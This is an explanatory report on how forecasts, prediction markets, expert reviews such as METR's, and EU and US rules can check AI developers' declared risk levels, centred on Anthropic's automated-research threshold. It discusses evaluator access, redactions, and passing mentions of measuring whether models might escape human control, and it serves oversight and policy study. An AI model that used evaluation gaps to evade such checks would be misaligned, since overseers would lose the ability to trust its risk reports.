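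Later panels made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. In a survey open from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI introduced on December 11 while the survey was still open, then scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still too low.

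In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened since. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

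AI Digest's respondents predicted scores on tests of AI ability more accurately than most forecasters. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on a set of machine-learning tasks and a little too high on a set of ordinary programming tasks. Their accuracy was partly due to lucky timing, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 had already scored higher on FrontierMath than the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of the following year, and those who answered after the announcement raised their forecasts.

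Their revenue forecasts were much worse. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI also checked the ranges that some forecasters were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five tests of ability, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Declared levels are probably harder to forecast than test scores but easier than revenue, because they depend both on test scores, which this group could predict fairly well, and on decisions by a company's managers, for which there is no trend to extrapolate.

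When forecasts are used to check developers, the direction of these errors is more worrying than their size. People who expect AI to progress slowly will tend to agree with a developer that declares too low a level, and to doubt one that correctly declares a high level. They would therefore be worst at catching the mistake that commercial pressure makes most likely. The forecasts of the laboratory trial erred the other way. Still, when a developer and a panel of superforecasters agree that a model is below a threshold, their agreement is less reassuring than it first appears.

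Todd's finding about company leaders suggests that outsiders can check a company's risk report, for free, against what its leaders say elsewhere. If executives tell investors that their models will soon do the work of a research team, but the company treats that threshold as distant in its risk report, outsiders can ask which statement the company believes.

### Who bets, and who already knows

Many people are willing to bet on AI companies. The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. It also reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, put the chance that OpenAI would announce human-level AI in the following year at 11% to 15%. That question is also about a developer's declaration, but it attracts money because human-level AI is a widely known idea, unlike risk levels such as CBRN-4.

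Markets with few traders can produce prices that contradict each other. The five traders in Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would report ASL-4 before the first half of 2028, but only a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half, even though the later deadline includes everything that meets the earlier one. A trader could have bet against the earlier date at 50 and for the later one at 48, paying 98 for a guaranteed return of at least 100, but nobody had done so. Small markets can still do well on easier questions. The 13 traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* put the chance for 2025 at 7%, and no such announcement came.

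Real-money markets can also produce inconsistent forecasts. In the summer of 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet company Solflare listed contracts titled *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* They showed a 99% chance of release before September 1 but only 94% before November 1. Any release before September 1 is also before November 1, so these forecasts were inconsistent unless some of the prices were left over from old trades.

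The rules of that contract also show how hard it is to keep insiders out. They forbid trading by anyone with important nonpublic information and by employees of the organization that verifies the result. They name that organization as OpenAI, so the second ban, read literally, applies to the wrong company's employees. The first ban would still cover Anthropic employees who had such information, but to enforce it the exchange would have to find out who they were and what they knew.

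The 200 or more Anthropic employees who see each full risk report could know the declared level before it is announced. If they traded, the market price would become a better guide to the announcement, at the expense of everyone who had bet without that information, but not necessarily a better guide to the model itself. An employee who knew that a sentence would contain the words "not yet determined" could have made money in the market whose rules excluded hedged wording, without having any view on whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Someone who could choose the wording would have an even better opportunity. Keeping all these people out makes the market fairer, but the remaining traders still have only the public documents.

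In larger markets, traders would probably have corrected the impossible ASL-4 prices within hours. But larger markets would not have helped the three people on Manifold interpret Anthropic's announcement, and with real money at stake, losing traders would have had more reason to dispute the answer.

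## Expert reviews of developers' risk reports

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its staff have read unpublished documents, questioned Anthropic employees and examined data on models the company never released. In 2026 they twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of AI automating research. In May they agreed with the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. In November they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold.

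### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understood that field best. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude models already did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show what a model was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

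Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought this almost impossible had to choose the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%.

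Five of the 16 employees chose a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never gone back and answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but it had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one blank.

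The wording also favored a reassuring result. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the risk level at stake, and the introduction described employees' answers as a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the coarse answer options a significant problem, and the wording, follow-up messages and small sample minor ones. It had read only summaries of the messages, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer.

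METR's most far-reaching criticism was that showing Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research did not show that the risk was low. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people still chose the direction of the research, the research would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. METR also thought it likely that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this.

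METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and some results from its internal monitoring, which METR found helpful but insufficient. Outside evidence persuaded METR: its own tests, and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. By May, a forecaster who had predicted that Opus 4.6 would not automate research would have looked right, and so would Anthropic. Forecasts are scored on outcomes, so a score would not have exposed the weak reasoning that METR found.

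The review also led to some corrections. METR showed Anthropic its list of disagreements in March, and by late April METR expected the company to fix the miscounted answer and clarify that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements. On May 8, METR published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed these changes.

### How forecasters would have run the survey

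An organizer of forecasts would have let the 16 employees give any probability from 0% to 100%. METR recommended this too, or at least an option such as "<1% chance". The published result would have been the same whether each of the 15 people who ended up below 50% had a probability of 2% in mind, which would support Anthropic's conclusion, or 40%, which would be evidence of a serious risk.

The original answers were more worrying than the final ones. If the five people who chose an option other than "unlikely" meant a chance of at least 50%, the average of the 16 original probabilities was at least about 16% (5 × 50% ÷ 16), even if the other 11 people thought a drop-in replacement impossible. It could have been as high as 66%. Some of the five had apparently misunderstood the question, so the true average may have been lower, but a survey with such a wide range of possible averages can't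 establish that a risk is very low.

Written resolution rules would have reduced the misunderstanding. Forecasters could have taken "drop-in replacement" to mean anything from a helpful assistant to a colleague who needs no supervision. A better question would give a date, describe the job and state who decides whether the model can do it. It would leave out what the company expects and how it will use the answers.

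When people misread a question, the organizer should send the same clarification to everyone. Anthropic wrote only to those whose answers implied more risk. If two of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, and would have given a higher probability after an explanation, Anthropic would not have found out. Correcting only the mistakes that overstate risk lowers the final figure, even if mistakes in both directions are equally common. Collecting answers anonymously also helps, since an employee who discusses an alarming answer with a colleague knows which answer would be more convenient for the company. The organizer can publish the answers from before and after the clarification, so that readers see how much they changed.

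Anthropic could also have scored its employees' forecasts, because the question had a three-month limit that had roughly run out when METR published its review. It could have given Opus 4.6 a sample of assignments that entry-level researchers had completed, and asked judges to compare the work without knowing who had done it. An employee who had said 5% would have a Brier score of 0.0025 if the model failed and 0.9025 if it succeeded, compared with 0.2025 and 0.3025 for one who had said 45%. One question would reveal little about anyone's judgment, but Anthropic releases several models a year, so by repeating the question for each one it could soon have learned which employees' forecasts to trust.

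METR doubted that the employees' probabilities would have been accurate, especially for what a model they had barely used could do with the best tools. When it published its own survey of technical workers that May, METR called surveys in general "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes a later Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wanted to know how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent on it. It also asked for named leaders' considered estimates, with precise definitions, which would be much closer to a scorable forecast.

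### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but its best tests had stopped being informative, so it held that rating with "noticeably less conviction", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

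Anthropic's threshold now included the acceleration that METR had warned about in the spring, and would count as met if the pace of AI progress doubled. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The private version also contained data on several early signs of acceleration, and METR calculated that one of them pointed to a factor of 1.97.

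The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. A reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A probability would have been more informative still. If Anthropic had reported a 35% chance (an invented figure) that it had already crossed the threshold, regulators and forecasters would have read the report very differently, even with the same central estimate.

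In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious. The warning came late, however, as METR published its review 113 days after July 15, when Anthropic was already using newer models.

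### Measuring the acceleration

On the same day METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

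The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. The full uncertainty is larger, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

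When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too steep. Or its models may be less specialized for tests than other companies' models. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow before late 2025, so a comparison with that period would exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's threshold, however, was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August report. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers a little in 2024 and 2025, the acceleration relative to unassisted research was larger than METR's figure.

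METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors, such as hiring, had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by 1.8. Anthropic's policy counts the whole acceleration as long as AI is a plausible cause, so the doubling would still meet the threshold. A company that counted only AI's contribution could conclude from the same data that it had not met the threshold.

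Employees' impressions were again a poor guide. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that models improved 12 times faster. If half the time needed to develop a model went to work that AI made 12 times faster, and the other half went to training runs that took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.85 times faster.

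### The declaration of November 10

Five days after METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had written about models that existed in July, so Anthropic had not conceded METR's point, but had reached a similar practical result on different grounds that its policy allows.

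It is not publicly known whether METR's review influenced the declaration. The timing suggests that it might have, and Anthropic knew METR's conclusions before November 5 because it had to decide what to redact. But Anthropic had privately admitted in August that it might have crossed the threshold, and its models had kept improving since. After the reviews came out, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa, who cites an Associated Press report. Anthropic might have made the same announcement without the review, and its lawyers had their own reasons to get the wording right before a sale of shares.

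Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not carried out the investigation, compared its findings with Anthropic's policy and also wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted this on November 9, the day before Anthropic's declaration. Anyone forecasting then whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met had much better evidence than a week earlier, and all of it came from reviewers with access.

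### What outsiders could have known

Before METR's study, well-informed outsiders expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The two people who forecast Anthropic's research level on Metaculus had given a date in August 2027. All of them underestimated the pace of AI progress, as forecasters in earlier studies had.

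By October, though, a forecaster could have predicted METR's estimate fairly closely from public documents. Six weeks before METR's study appeared, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and the card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku, implied about 1.7. A sensible forecast would have been 1.7. METR's estimate rose to about 1.9 when it added newer models that Anthropic had used only internally.

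Access made more difference to the interpretation. Judging by released models alone, an outsider could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR could also date each model from when most employees could use it instead of from its launch, which matters because a model can help to build its successor long before the public hears of it. Only someone with the private report could know that Anthropic itself considered a doubling plausible in August.

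*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That finding bears directly on Anthropic's threshold, which requires a trend likely to bring further acceleration. But much of what METR learned is not public, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, outside forecasters can't check the finding themselves and can only decide how far to trust METR.

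METR's staff had eleven weeks and far more data than any forecaster, and they still did not all agree. They also stated their main conclusions in words that nobody can score, such as "plausible", which might mean a 20% or a 60% chance that the July models had crossed the threshold. METR had criticized Anthropic for offering its employees no answer more precise than "under 50%". It could have met the same standard by asking each reviewer for a probability before they discussed the evidence. Readers would then have known how divided the team was, and a later investigation with better data might have shown which reviewers were right.

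### Access, payment and the right to publish

METR's access grew during 2026, but on terms that changed from one review to the next.

| Published | Subject | What METR could examine | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | February report on automated research | Survey questions, an unpublished supplement and answers to METR's questions | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it did neither |
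| May 19 | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Internal models, their written reasoning and unpublished evidence | The companies chose which unpublished evidence METR could reveal but could not edit the report |
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit METR's summary; METR approved the final text |
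| October 20 | August report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it made no redactions |
| November 5 | August report on automated research, and the acceleration study | The private report, scores of unreleased models, training data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact unpublished information, and removed most of the key evidence |

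The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR read drafts with and without redactions. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had "no editorial control". METR's editorial freedom did not steadily increase, though. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026), Anthropic could edit the summary, which also appeared in Anthropic's system card.

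Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that they made small changes after comments from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic changed its approach, and they expected different terms in future.

The new approach dates from October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But a company rarely needs a veto if it can remove the evidence. In the spring, Anthropic had the right to block METR's review, and the public could read all of it. In November, METR could freely state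 its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them. The reviewers had seen far more sensitive material by then, so there was more to remove.

Anthropic also kept control over the scope of the autumn study. It could refuse individual requests. Midway through the study, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that subject. The reviewers could not try the unreleased models, although they had not asked to.

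METR took no payment for the study, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Unlike the rival rating agencies that gained access to data under Rule 17g-5, which had nobody to pay for their work, METR has donors. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR does depend on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. One member of the team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

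The consulting firm Accenture is in a more awkward position because Anthropic pays it to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), and the record of credit ratings supports that preference.

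### Secrecy and its critics

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is stronger here than it would be for most company secrets, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger.

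The argument justifies hiding the details from competitors, but not necessarily from everyone. A government or a second evaluator could examine the same evidence in confidence. Anthropic alone chose the redactions, and it benefits commercially from them whether or not they also make the world safer. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, wants Congress to subpoena the full version. METR did what it could within the rules by publishing a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe.

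In September, SE Gyges, a writer on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's November verdict is some evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic, because it told the public that the company might have crossed a threshold that the company said it had not. The abandoned check on computing power supports Gyges's criticism that METR lacks authority.

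Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more about the claims and methods evaluators have to work with. AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that other researchers can't develop safety standards without public evidence, because they would have to base them on private judgments. Giving METR more access would not solve this, because it would only move the private judgment from the company to an evaluator who may be more impartial but is no easier to check.

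Events in 2026 also partly support the charge that developers reinterpret a threshold when they reach it. In February, Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher. When five did not rule it out, Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of something else or had changed their minds. Since July, the threshold in its policy has been whether AI could replace all of its researchers and engineers at an acceptable cost, which is much harder. In August, when one indicator was at 1.97, Anthropic told the public that it had not reached two. Each decision can be defended, but all of them delayed a declaration that the threshold had been reached.

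The new wording also worked against Anthropic in some ways, because a doubling of progress can happen long before AI replaces everyone, and the policy also counts progress that the company only expects. Anthropic used the provision on expected progress in November, when it could have kept arguing about whether its current models had doubled progress. In August, it had also disclosed much that it was not required to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the August report a moderately positive surprise, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst. METR's comparison of the two versions found one important omission, which only a reader with both documents could have found.

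## Rules and designs for using forecasts as a check

None of the main rules for advanced AI in the European Union or the United States gives legal effect to outside forecasts. The European rules come closest, because they call for developers to forecast their own progress and they allow a panel of independent experts to prompt an investigation.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can meet them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code about severe risks. For dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, companies that sign must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate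 can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain their assumptions.

The estimate may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". It is unclear whether the forecasts and surveys must also come from AI companies, and a company is free to ignore all of these sources. In March 2026 a taskforce of companies that had signed the Code discussed combining their estimates into one industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined figure would put pressure on a company whose date was much later than everyone else's. But all the companies have a similar commercial reason to prefer late dates, so their average would not be an independent check.

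Past accuracy also counts under the Code, at least in principle. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its methods, and the Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. In two of the Metaculus questions on declared levels, the declaration took about two-thirds as long as forecasters had predicted. If a company with the same record now expects to reach the next tier in 18 months, it should plan for 12.

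The Code's rules on outside testers are much stricter than its rules on forecasts. Independent evaluators must test a model before release unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Those findings could settle forecasting questions without anyone having to trust the company.

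The AI Act also created a scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (European Commission, *Article 90*). The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

An alert needs a majority of the panel's 60 members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), so there would be no alert if only 30 suspected a serious danger. The panel must give reasons and can include information it has gathered itself, so it could cite a forecast. It could also ask each member for a probability before voting, which would show the Commission how worried the experts were even if the vote failed.

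### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require them to use outside parties, so a company could truthfully answer that none were involved.

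The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer declares a model to be below a threshold when a panel with a strong record has publicly put the chance that the model crosses it at 60%, the state's lawyers might ask whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning, but the forecast would be only one piece of evidence. Developers may redact what they publish, but they must describe the reasons and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

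New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Earlier drafts required an outside audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

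Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from disclosure to verification. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, but if the framework's risk threshold is vague enough, a company can comply fully and still declare too low a risk level.

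In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models before release. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dean Ball, who thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and objected that the administration was classifying the details of how the system would work. Outsiders can't forecast the result of a government test if they don't know what the test measures or whether anyone will publish the result.

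A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further than the Illinois law. According to Transformer, the government would license outside auditors to judge both whether a developer follows its own policy and whether its precautions are adequate. The June draft did not require companies to obey the auditors, but an aide to one of its two sponsors said the final bill would. In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, and it faced opposition in both parties. The bill would give force to auditors' judgments rather than to forecasts.

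### Grades for frameworks and opinions on thresholds

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has graded developers' frameworks from outside. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

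These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether companies keep their promises or how well the promised measures would work. A company could therefore get a good grade and still misjudge its next model, or get a poor grade for writing little down even though it acts carefully. The graders also can't build up a record of accuracy as forecasters can, because no later event will show whether 34% was the right grade. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that earned the top score.

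The grades are more useful for finding commitments that are too vague to forecast. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Combining the best practices of all the companies would earn only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, the area closest to declared risk levels, compared with 75% for governance.

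In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. In September and October 2024, 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society rated 98 statements. They generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and they worried about conflicts of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many levels there should be.

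Most of the people invited to take the survey belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and fewer than half took part. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool. It is good evidence that specialists want outside verification, but testers or auditors could provide that without forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify every assumption behind their safety tests, so that outside experts can review them. If the experts found the justification inadequate, the developer would have to stop. Forecasters could estimate the probability that many of these assumptions hold, for example that another team could not get a much higher score from the same model. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that forecasts of future models' abilities had no track record, and that there might be too few generations of models to establish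 one before a dangerous model arrived.

### Panels for disputed questions and broken promises

Some forecasters have proposed a resolution council, a trusted group that decides the answers to questions that no single event can settle. An organizer who wants to know how much work AI will have automated by 2035 would ask people to predict the council's best estimate in that year. For a declared risk level, people would predict whether the council will decide that a model had crossed the threshold. Such a council would have helped with the disputed ASL-3 questions on Manifold.

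The drawback is that forecasters then do best by predicting the council, including its mistakes. Forecasters who expect its members to avoid offending AI companies will lower their forecasts to match. A council that sees the developer's confidential evidence and has no financial ties to the company is less likely to distort the forecasts in this way.

Forecasters could also predict whether companies will keep their safety commitments. Under one proposal, an action counts as a commitment if a framework introduces it with words such as "will" or "shall" and makes it a condition for going ahead. Whoever judges the outcome would read the text in the way most favorable to the company. Vague wording is a problem here too, because a company that promises security that makes theft by criminals "unlikely" could claim to have kept its word at a 45% risk of theft.

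The same proposal treats a formal weakening of a commitment as a breach. Since Anthropic often rewords its thresholds, someone would have to decide whether each change weakened the policy or only clarified it. Forecasts of broken promises would still be useful because they directly concern the company's candor, though a company that keeps all its promises can still be wrong about its model.

### A worked example for one biology threshold

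The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer plans to release a model in ten weeks, and an independent organizer wants to check whether the model has crossed a biological weapons threshold.

The developer and the organizer first fix the wording of the threshold, which is that the model "significantly helps" people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon with catastrophic potential. They define "significantly helps" as at least doubling such a person's chance of success. If the developer later changes its policy, the old wording still applies to this model. Otherwise the question could become impossible to score, as AI Digest's persuasion question did after OpenAI dropped the category. The drawback is that a poor definition stays in force until the next model.

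The organizer then names an outside test in which 300 people with basic scientific training will spend a day planning and troubleshooting harmless laboratory procedures. Half will use the model with its refusals switched off, and half will have only the internet. The result counts as positive if the group with the model scores at least 15 points higher on a 100-point scale. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the test can easily distinguish a 15-point gain from no gain.

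The test tasks are new and secret, so the developer can't train the model on them. Writing new ones for every model is expensive. Two biosecurity specialists check everything the organizer publishes, because an attacker could learn from a detailed question which steps are hardest or where a model helps most. As a result, forecasters know less about the test. The test also leaves out hands-on skills, and the need for those skills may partly explain why AI helped so little in the Active Site trial. A positive result therefore does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

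A panel of seven experts will decide that question six months after release, using the test result and the developer's confidential data. Its members can't take part as forecasters or have a financial interest in the developer.

Seven weeks before release, 30 paid forecasters submit their answers privately. Half are biosecurity specialists and half are generalists with good records. Their median answers are as follows:

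| Question | Forecasters | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the outside test be positive? | 50% | 40% |
| If it is, will the panel decide that the model had crossed the threshold? | 40% | 10% |
| If it is not, will the panel decide that the model had crossed? | 4% | 2% |
| Will the developer declare that the model has crossed? | 15% | "No" |

The forecasts imply a 22% overall chance of a crossing (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4%). The forecasters put the chance of a declaration at only 15%, so they expect the developer to declare at most about two-thirds of crossings.

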